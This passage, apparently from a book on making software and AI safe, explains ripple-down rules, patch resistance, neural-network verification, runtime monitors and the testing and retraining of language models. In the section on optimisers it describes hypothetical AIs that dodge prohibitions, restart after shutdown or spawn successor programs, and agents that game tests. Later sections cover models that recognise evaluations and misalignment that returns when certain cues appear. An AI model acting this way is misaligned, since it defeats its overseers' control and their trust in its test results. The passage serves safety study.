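Another way to build a rule base is to accept that it will consist of patches and limit what each patch can affect. Compton and colleagues developed this method, called *ripple-down rules*, after a medical laboratory had trouble maintaining Garvan ES1, an expert system that added comments to blood-test reports. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, uses animals as an example to explain the method.

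Suppose the first rule classifies any animal that croaks as a frog. The software stores the frog that prompted the rule as its *cornerstone case*. It then encounters a toad, which also croaks, and classifies it as a frog. To correct this, the expert must name a feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The software then adds an exception to the frog rule, so that a croaking animal with short back legs is classified as a toad. It rejects "reproduces in water" as a reason because that is also true of the stored frog.

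The software tests the exception only on animals that reach the frog rule and croak, so the patch cannot make it classify a leopard as a toad. It also still classifies the stored frog correctly. An expert can therefore add a rule without knowing the rest of the rule base, which XCON's programmers could not do.

The method has had heavy use in practice. The slides *Ripple Down Rules* report on seven rule bases that pathologists built at a large private practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia. The software interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists added 16,558 rules, about one for every 380 cases. This took them 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule. The slides also give an error rate of 0.2%, marked with a question mark, which presumably excludes errors that no pathologist noticed. XCON is also not a fair comparison, because commenting on a blood test is easier to divide into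 separate cases than configuring a computer, where each step depends on earlier ones.

Keeping exceptions local leads to repetition. In the basic method, nobody deletes or changes a rule, and each case gets only one answer. Richards gives an example with five rules for five animals. If the expert later wants the software to also report whether each animal is a mammal or an amphibian, every rule needs its own exception, for a total of ten rules. A version that allows several answers per case needs eight.

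Checking a patch against cornerstone cases also protects only the cases that somebody has stored. If the next animal is a frog with unusually short legs, the software will call it a toad, even if it gave the right answer before the patch. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, tried having the software issue a warning when any value fell outside the range found in earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules. This caught many errors but not all. If earlier cases included pump settings of 50,000 × 1 and 1 × 50,000, the software would give no warning for 50,000 × 50,000, because each number is within its range.

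Ripple-down rules would not have prevented the conflict between patches A and B either, because patch B changed the sensor reading, not the rules. The stored case of a blocked line would still contain the old reading of 1, so the software would handle that case correctly while mishandling every new blockage.

### Problems that resist patching

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a difficulty *patch-resistant* if simple fixes tend to make it reappear elsewhere. *Patch resistance*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives an example from early AI research. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar. Earthquakes also set off the alarm, and an alarm during an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. In ordinary logic, these three statements contradict each other whenever there is an earthquake, because the alarm then implies both that there is a burglar and that there isn't.

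Researchers invented *nonmonotonic* logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, so a rule can have an exception for earthquakes. But a neighbour might have seen someone climb out of a window during the earthquake, which calls for an exception to the exception, and according to Arbital the special cases never ended.

A model of causes handles all of this more compactly. Suppose that in 10,000 nights there are ten burglaries and one earthquake, and that the alarm sounds on those eleven nights and no others. Given only that the alarm has sounded, the probability of a burglary is 10/11, or about 91%. If the owner learns that there was an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary returns to the usual one in 1,000. This requires no separate rule for alarms during earthquakes. A passing lorry that shakes the house can be added as another cause of the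 alarm, and the neighbour's report as another effect of a burglary.

The exceptions multiplied because the logic had no way to represent what they had in common. The same is true of the pump's overflow patches, where one correct multiplication does more than any number of rules about dangerous products. A long list of exceptions is therefore a reason to look for a better general mechanism, though there may not be one. Arbital argues that there is no short description of what people value, so a programmer who tries to make an AI system do good through simple rules will keep finding cases the rules get wrong.

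### Software that searches for a way round

Patching is harder when the software is an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the action that scores best on some measure. Suppose a program chooses doses of a painkiller to get the lowest pain score, and more drug always lowers the score. It picks 150,000 units. The maker forbids infusions above 100,000 units, so the program picks one of 100,000 followed by one of 50,000. The maker then forbids more than 100,000 units in an hour, so the program schedules the second infusion 61 minutes after the first.

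Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why a patch that forbids one action can lead an AI to a similar one. The similar action usually scores nearly as well for the same reasons, so the search settles on the closest one that the patch does not cover. In the main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and then have to forbid it to administer heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that is not on any list, then to paying people to administer heroin. *Patch resistance* gives a similar example of an AI that can achieve more if nobody turns it off. When programmers forbid it to delete its shutdown function, it arranges to restart after being shut down. When they forbid that too, it builds another program to carry on its work.

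These examples are invented, but a real one dates from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make such swaps slower. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing down the fleet.

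Arbital gives three conditions for the pattern: the software is searching for something, the possibilities are too varied for anyone to list, and the programmers cannot state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly.

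In a comment on the article, a reader named Paul agreed with most of this but doubted that it would matter much. Paul argued that a design that maximises one thing and forbids a list of bad methods looks so hopeless that sensible people will not build it. The article's argument would then count only against that design. Yudkowsky replied that other designs would probably contain the same kind of search.

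The patch that rejects negative products left many dangerous settings close to the ones it blocks, but the ordinary pump does not search, so it has no tendency to move towards them. For a program like this, a patch that covers most of the dangerous cases removes most of the danger, provided the inputs do not change.

The rarity of the remaining unsafe settings offers less protection when someone is searching for a way past the checks. An attacker who wants to cause an overdose can use a solver to find one of these settings, however rare they are. Arbital notes that companies often respond to a new law by doing the nearest thing that is still legal. Similarly, a hurried nurse who finds that a pump refuses 150,000 units might split the dose without meaning any harm. An AI agent that keeps rewriting a patch until the tests pass is also searching, and may settle on the nearest program that the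 tests fail to reject.

The endless exceptions in nonmonotonic logic, by contrast, arose because the rules had the wrong form for the problem. That can happen in any program, whether or not it involves search by an optimiser. So "patches never work against an optimiser" and "this problem has too many special cases" are separate objections, and anyone who applies either to a real system has to show that the system meets that objection's conditions.

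The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI system could learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and the owner adds a prohibition each time. The robot could treat these prohibitions as examples, rather than as a list, and learn the general rule that it should not break vases. It needs some learning anyway to recognise a white vase in different rooms and in different light.

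Armstrong left open whether this would extend from vases to very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning children. If the owner complains only about breakages that somebody saw, the examples also fit a worse rule equally well, "do not break vases while anyone is watching". Arbital objects that a set of examples is unlikely to cover all the ways an action can be bad. Experiments can partly settle how much a system learns from a correction. In neural networks, one training change can also undo another.

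Arbital recommends listing what the software may do instead of what it may not. A dosing program limited to forty approved treatments may still choose the wrong one, but it cannot choose one that nobody approved. It also cannot offer a better treatment until somebody adds it to the list.

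## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network's weights stop changing when training ends. The network is then a fixed mathematical function, so an engineer can try to prove properties of it. The usual theorem is that for every input in some region, the output stays within stated limits. If a network replaced the pump's dose check, the region might be all r and t from 40,000 to 60,000, and the engineer would try to prove that the network rejects every pair in it, which doesn't require knowing why it rejects them.

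### A network with two units

Most of these proofs concern networks built from *ReLU* units. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest form of *bound propagation* computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer, as abstract interpretation does for the variables in ordinary programs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

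*Branch and bound* splits the region when the bounds are too loose. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the claim holds. If the upper bound for either case had still been above 1.5, the tool would have split that case again or searched it for a counterexample.

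Splitting takes a lot of computation, so the best tools try tighter bounds first. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, the x terms cancel and leave 1, which is the true maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the method finds it without splitting. In bigger networks, the lines usually leave a little slack at each unit, which builds up from layer to layer until the tool has to split.

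Each unit whose input could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. There are usually far fewer, because most units' inputs stay on one side of zero throughout a small region.

### How hard the problem is

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, such as a counterexample to a claim about a network, is easy to check. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. The classic example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

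To translate a 3-SAT problem into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, one unit computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs could also be fractions, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). For inputs between 0 and 1, this difference is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output is the sum of these differences. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0 amounts to proving that the clauses have no solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built this way, half of them solvable. They are useful because the right answers are known in advance.

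Until October 2026, many computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Because 3-SAT translates compactly into networks, verifying the hardest networks would then have taken exponential time too. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a proof checked in Lean, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Verification is still NP-complete, so a verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network exists if and only if P equals NP, which remains an open question.

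The new result also doesn't automatically make verification faster. Using a 3-SAT algorithm on a network requires translating in the other direction, from verification to 3-SAT, and the number of variables may grow with the number of weights, which can be the square of the number of units. If 100 units become 10,000 variables, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables would need about 2^753 steps, whereas splitting on every unit gives at most 2^100 cases.

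### Collision advice for drones

The best-known early success was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 units in six layers, with five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turns.

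Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network never reports that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Competitors now get 116 seconds for each problem.

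ACAS Xu suits this kind of proof unusually well because its five inputs each have a physical meaning. A region of inputs is therefore a set of real flight situations, and it can be large. But each theorem covers a single advisory, and whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how the pilots or autopilots respond to a series of advisories.

### What the tools can do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verification tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

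The problems vary a great deal:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| marks the safe states of a control system | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | a state marked safe leads only to other safe states |
| advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | certain advice never appears in certain situations |
| labels small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
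| estimates the remaining life of a machine part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | the estimate stays in a given range |
| draws a car at a requested distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | the car appears at about that distance |
| labels large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | the label survives small changes to some or all pixels |

The winner's 94% success rate covers only problems that participants proposed, and they often remove those that are too easy and set regions small enough to give the tools a chance of success. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of all networks that a tool can verify. The vision transformers are distantly related to language models, but their designers limited them to two or three layers, and these networks label only about 60% of photographs correctly.

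The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest car-drawing network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so there are few input dimensions to split. In one set of problems, networks that tools can already verify are rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more units that might switch, which makes them harder to verify.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, of which ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. One network trained for provability labels 83.54% correctly. For 66.04% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is right and stays right when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.19%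 of the photographs correctly, and the same property was proved at that larger limit for 35.49%.

A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but the tool proved it robust on fewer photographs, 60.28%. The wider network may not be any more fragile, because the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on another 14.33% of the photographs. The share on which the network is actually robust could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

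### Errors in the verifiers and in the arithmetic

These tools are complicated programs, and most of them report "proved" without producing a proof that anyone else can check. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test cases with answers known by construction, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in widely used verifiers.

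As with language models that write proofs, the remedy is to have the tool produce a certificate that a small, trusted program can check. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes AI systems that supply such certificates with their results. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside Lean and can check certificates from linear bound propagation. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

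A different gap comes from rounding. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. So a unit that computes

> ReLU((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)

should return 1 when x is 1, but the computer returns 0. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 1. Graphics processors may also add numbers in different orders, so a proof about exact arithmetic may hold on one machine and fail on another.

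Real networks seldom contain numbers like these, and a proof with some margin can absorb small errors. If the exact output is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, a rounding error of 0.0001 does no harm, though someone still has to show that the error is that small. Small errors matter when the output is close to the limit. Earlier competitions let a counterexample break the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with a point just outside the region, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the region. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. TorchLean defines both kinds of arithmetic, and at least one competitor, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

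### Certificates that hold with high probability

*Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, gives up certainty so that it can work on networks of any size. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If someone alters the photograph slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps with the old one, so the vote can change only a little.

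How far the photograph can move depends on how one-sided the vote is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label. The label cannot change within a distance of

> σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve below which a share p of it lies. Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it. If 1,000 copies all come out as "stop sign", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so with σ = 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the certified distance is about 0.69.

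The limit of 0.69 is the total distance over all the colour values in a photograph. A photograph with 150,528 values can change by 0.69 in one value, or by less than half of 1/255 in every value at once. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, at a distance of 0.5.

The formula is a theorem and covers every change within the distance, including one that an attacker chooses. The only uncertainty comes from the sample, which might be unrepresentative up to one time in twenty at this confidence level. The certificate applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network, so a car that relied on it would have to run the network 1,000 times per photograph. Two VNN-COMP entrants, NNV and n2v, offer a different kind of probabilistic guarantee for networks too large for their exact methods. They use a statistical technique called conformal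 prediction, which bounds how often the outputs for randomly drawn inputs will fall outside a range. This is less useful against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

### From a photograph to a pedestrian

One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns networks that recognise road signs. It has 45 properties, covering three networks, three photographs for each network and five sizes of disturbance for each photograph. Proving all of them would cover slight changes to nine photographs. In another set, about cameras on indoor robots, typical movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

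Proofs over larger regions would help, but they would not prove that the car never hits a pedestrian. To state that as a property of the network, an engineer would need a precise definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has.

Some researchers get round this by adding a second network that generates the images. In one VNN-COMP problem, this network takes an aircraft's position on a taxiway, its heading and two numbers that vary the scenery, and generates the image the camera would capture. The first network uses that image to steer. A theorem can then refer to positions on the taxiway instead of pixels. But it holds only for images that the second network can generate, and a real camera with rain on its lens may produce others.

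The VNN-COMP problems closest to chatbots are a set of 1,080 about sentences. One of the set's two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, because EU law requires a truthful answer. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof of this doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a user's own wording may fall outside every box.

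Most of what a language model should do has no formal specification. One can state precisely that its output must be valid computer code or must not contain a certain password, but no formula defines an honest answer or one that wouldn't help a poisoner, because both depend on what the words mean and what the reader already knows.

### Proving the software that runs the network

Keystone, Donaldson's project to verify the software that runs language models, avoids the problem of the missing specification by proving only that the software computes what the weights determine. This is difficult because, for speed, the software stores and reuses earlier calculations, moves pieces of them around in memory and combines requests from different people. The project is also meant to address the risk that one user's data might leak to another on the same processor, or that an attacker might bring down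 the whole service.

Suppose the pump's maker replaces the dose check with a trained network that accepts 50,000 × 50,000. Software that runs the network correctly will accept it every time, because the fault is in the function that the weights define. Donaldson's theorem takes the weights as given, so it doesn't rule out this fault.

A proof that two implementations compute the same function would still make other evidence more useful. If developers test a network on one machine and deploy it on another with different optimisations, the test results carry over only if both compute the same function. With floating-point arithmetic, the theorem also has to specify which rounding differences are allowed.

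### Proofs around an unproved network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe without proving anything about the neural network inside it. The standard design, which Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), combines a simple *runtime monitor*, like those in aircraft, with a simple fallback controller. The monitor checks each action the network proposes before it takes effect and hands control to the fallback if the action might be dangerous.

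Suppose a network drives a vehicle along a straight road, and the fallback is to brake. The vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks ten times a second. The network outputs a command to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the vehicle would travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.2² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40.8 metres. The monitor should therefore allow the acceleration only if the road is clear for at least 42.8 metres.

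The monitor applies this rule at every check, so the vehicle can always stop in time and never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on the network, which could have a trillion parameters or choose its actions at random.

The proof depends on how well the brakes work. On a wet road that halves their effect, the vehicle needs 83.6 metres to stop, and a monitor designed for dry roads will let it get too close. The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of how far the road is clear. If another neural network measures this from camera images and misses a pedestrian, the monitor will allow the acceleration. Proving that the network won't miss one again requires specifying what a pedestrian is. A rule about stationary obstacles also doesn't help if someone steps into the road ten metres ahead. An engineer could cover that case by assuming that anyone on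 the pavement may step out at any moment, but then the vehicle would have to drive very slowly through every town.

The system also needs a safe fallback. A road vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A pump can withhold a dose, which is safe for some drugs and dangerous for others. A chatbot can easily decline to answer, but its monitor has to detect that an answer is harmful. In practice that usually takes another learned model, which also lacks a proof.

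### Guaranteed safe AI

The braking example contains equations for how the vehicle moves, a rule that it must not hit anything and a proof that a vehicle moving according to the equations will obey the rule. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same structure for AI systems in general, and call the three parts a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification rather than a certainty that it won't.

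The world model should include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, but it can leave out irrelevant details, such as the vehicle's colour. Where details are uncertain, the model should if possible make cautious assumptions, such as the wettest road.

Most of the objections concern the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the calculations that structural engineers use for bridges, and finds it far more ambitious because it seeks very strong proofs. Engineers know a great deal about steel, and a bridge can do only a few things. The world model would have to predict what a new molecule does in a human body if the AI system designs medicines, or what people do if the system advises a government.

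The problem is worse for a system that searches for plans than for a bridge, because the search can lead the system to errors in the world model. If the model leaves out some way of doing harm, plans that do harm in that way will pass the verifier. The search may well favour those plans, for the same reasons that it favours the nearest action a patch doesn't forbid.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who favours provably safe systems, replied that proving something about a model doesn't require simulating everything it might do. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If a weight of mass m moves without friction on a spring of stiffness k, its energy ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is its speed and x is its distance from its resting point. Suppose someone pulls the weight 10 centimetres from that point and lets go. All the energy is then in the second term. Since the first term can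 never be negative, the second can never exceed its starting value, which proves without any simulation that x will never exceed 10 centimetres.

This shows that such proofs need not be impossibly long. The objection to the model still stands, because a real spring can snap and the equation doesn't account for that.

A stronger reply, in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that people should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, instead of trying to prove that whatever system exists is safe. This works for ordinary programs, where a regulator can reject a pump whose safety is too hard to prove. It would also work for an AI system confined to a setting that people can model well, such as a railway or a chemical reactor. It would help much less with a general assistant, because users want it to deal with parts of the world that nobody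 can model.

Omohundro also suggests a more limited target, the hardware that AI runs on. Provable protections in hardware could put hard limits on how much computing power an AI system can use and on its ability to copy itself. A chip is much easier to model than a society, but the proof would still have to assume that nobody tampers with the chip in a way the model omits.

Sarma, Irving and colleagues surveyed formal-methods experts in 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. People can write a specification for such infrastructure, as they can for Keystone. Even if the experts were confident that formal methods could secure it, that would not settle whether anyone can prove that the model running on it behaves safely.

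## Testing and patching learned models

Developers of language models can formally specify little of what the models should do, so they mainly test the models and fix whatever goes wrong. Testing and fixing are both harder than with ordinary programs.

### What a test score leaves out

Suppose the pump's maker tests the network that replaced the dose check, using 10,000 decisions by pharmacists that were kept out of its training. Only five involve settings near 50,000 × 50,000. If the network accepts all five overdoses and gets everything else right, it scores 99.95%. On a ward where one request in ten has settings like these, the same network is wrong 10% of the time. As with a failure-free record, the score holds only for the operational profile it came from.

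Even within one kind of question, a high average can hide failures on close variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

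The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was wrong in 2.2% of its answers. If those errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). Its strict score was higher, at 92.4%, because it nearly always got a given question right every time or wrong every time. Repeating a question to such a model therefore reveals very little. Other models were less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

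Changing the question reveals more. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed exactly one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which received 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions received 11 in total. A majority vote among these models would have been wrong on that version, for much the same reason that voting disappointed in N-version programming.

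These figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. There is also no human figure comparable to the 85.8%, because nobody asked people 16 times. They answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

With an ordinary program, coverage at least shows which lines no test has run. Line coverage is little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same few lines of arithmetic. Researchers have instead tried measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of units whose output passes some threshold in at least one test. High neuron coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%.

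Later measures dropped the threshold and were based on how widely the outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises a leading one. If two tests make a unit output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so more testing has lowered the coverage. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Running the 5 and −5 tests first gives 62.5, while running them last gives 100. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

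These measures also find few errors in language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared inputs that make a model fail with inputs that merely contain noise, and the failing ones added only 0.32% more coverage. The measures were better at showing how varied a set of tests was. This is useful, but coverage shows much more about a pump's source code.

Language models can also often tell tests from real use. The 12 models examined in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time. The studies cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reach different conclusions about how much this changes models' behaviour.

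### Retraining on failures

Developers can try to correct a wrong answer by adding the right one to the training data and training the model further, a process called *fine-tuning*. This can change any of the model's weights, and because every other answer also depends on those weights, correcting one answer can alter others.

The two-unit network from the discussion of proofs, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the output at x = 1 should be 0.5 instead of 1. Training might halve the first unit's contribution, which would correct the output at 1 but also halve the output at every other positive x, whether or not it was wrong. Outputs for negative inputs would stay the same. A rule that rejects only 50,000 × 50,000 fixes too little, whereas retraining may fix unreported failures on nearby inputs but may also break correct results on nearby inputs.

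Researchers call it a *negative flip* when a new version of a model gets something wrong that the old version got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that negative flips were common in language software even after the slightest changes to training. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in successive releases of small open models. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5, a net gain of about 63 questions. It correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had got wrong, but it also missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had got right.

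In many of those flips, the older model had probably just guessed the right answer by luck. The models had to answer without reasoning first, the older one got fewer than half the questions right, and the flips were concentrated where its confidence had been low. The flip rate depends heavily on the task. On school mathematics problems, where the same two models could work step by step, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers flipped. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of more than 60% in the worst cases, with more flips when the overall improvement was small.

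*MUSCLE* describes an add-on, trained to be compatible with the old version, that reduces flips while keeping most of the improvement. Sheng and Lu instead tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in one of three cases, by 1.8 points. In the other two, it gave up as many improvements as it repaired regressions, or slightly more.

A developer should therefore check a retrained model by comparing it with the old one question by question, because the flips don't show up in an average. The developer should also try new variants of the failure that prompted the retraining, since a model that now handles only the reported prompt has passed the same weak test as the pump's patch against negative products.

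A behaviour can disappear from the usual tests but remain in the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on models that became *misaligned* (here, gave many kinds of harmful answers) after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Mixing harmless data into the training, or training further on helpful and harmless answers, suppressed the harmful answers on ordinary prompts, but they returned when a prompt contained cues from the original bad examples.

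### Training against a search for failures

In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. For an image classifier, a program finds the slight change to each photograph that most increases the classifier's error, then adds the altered photograph to the training data with its correct label. For a language model, people or other models write prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour.

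All the weights can change here too, and accuracy on ordinary inputs tends to fall, as it does when developers train image networks to be easier to verify.

Developers should check the result with a different search from the one used in training, since the network may have learned to resist only that one. A robustness proof is better if the network is small enough for one. Even a new test can mislead when the network is a language model, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training that OpenAI used against covert misbehaviour. The misbehaviour became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, and the published results don't show how much.

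### Editing the weights

A developer can also change chosen weights directly and, in small networks, can prove that the changed network meets a list of requirements. This is hard because changing an early weight may switch later units on or off, so the output doesn't change in proportion. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by using two sets of weights. One set stays fixed and determines which units are on, and the other calculates the values. If the developer changes a single layer of the second set, the outputs change in proportion, and standard software can find the smallest change that meets the requirements.

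In the paper's example, the network outputs −0.5 for one input, where the answer should be between −1 and −0.8, and −1 for another, where it should be between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the changes to three weights, the requirements are:

> −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8
>
> −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The first requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. But setting Δ₂ to 0.6 alone would lower the second output from −1 to −1.9, further from where it should be. Also raising Δ₃ to about 1.13 brings that output up to −0.2, and no repair has a smaller total change. A programmer who patched the two outputs separately could easily have gone back and forth between them.

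The proof covers only the inputs on the list. A small change will probably leave the network's behavior on other inputs much the same, but this isn't guaranteed. Somebody also has to state each correct output as a range of numbers, which is easy for a dose but practically impossible for a tactful reply.

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a language model, such as knowledge about dangerous viruses. This is called *unlearning*. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured what other knowledge is lost. They started from 584 biological topics, used Wikipedia to find subjects at increasing distances from them, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions. All eight unlearning methods they tried on an 8-billion-parameter model also damaged knowledge of nearby subjects, and the damage faded with distance. For instance, a model made to forget virology might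 do worse on questions about allergies. Results on three other models were nearly identical, which suggests that the pattern of damage depends more on the method than on the model. Asking questions at increasing distances seems a sensible check for any edit, because testing only the removed topic and general knowledge could miss damage in between.

### Filters around the model

A filter is separate software, often another network, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. It changes which answers reach the user but not the model's weights, so it cannot make the model itself worse, and developers can remove it quickly.

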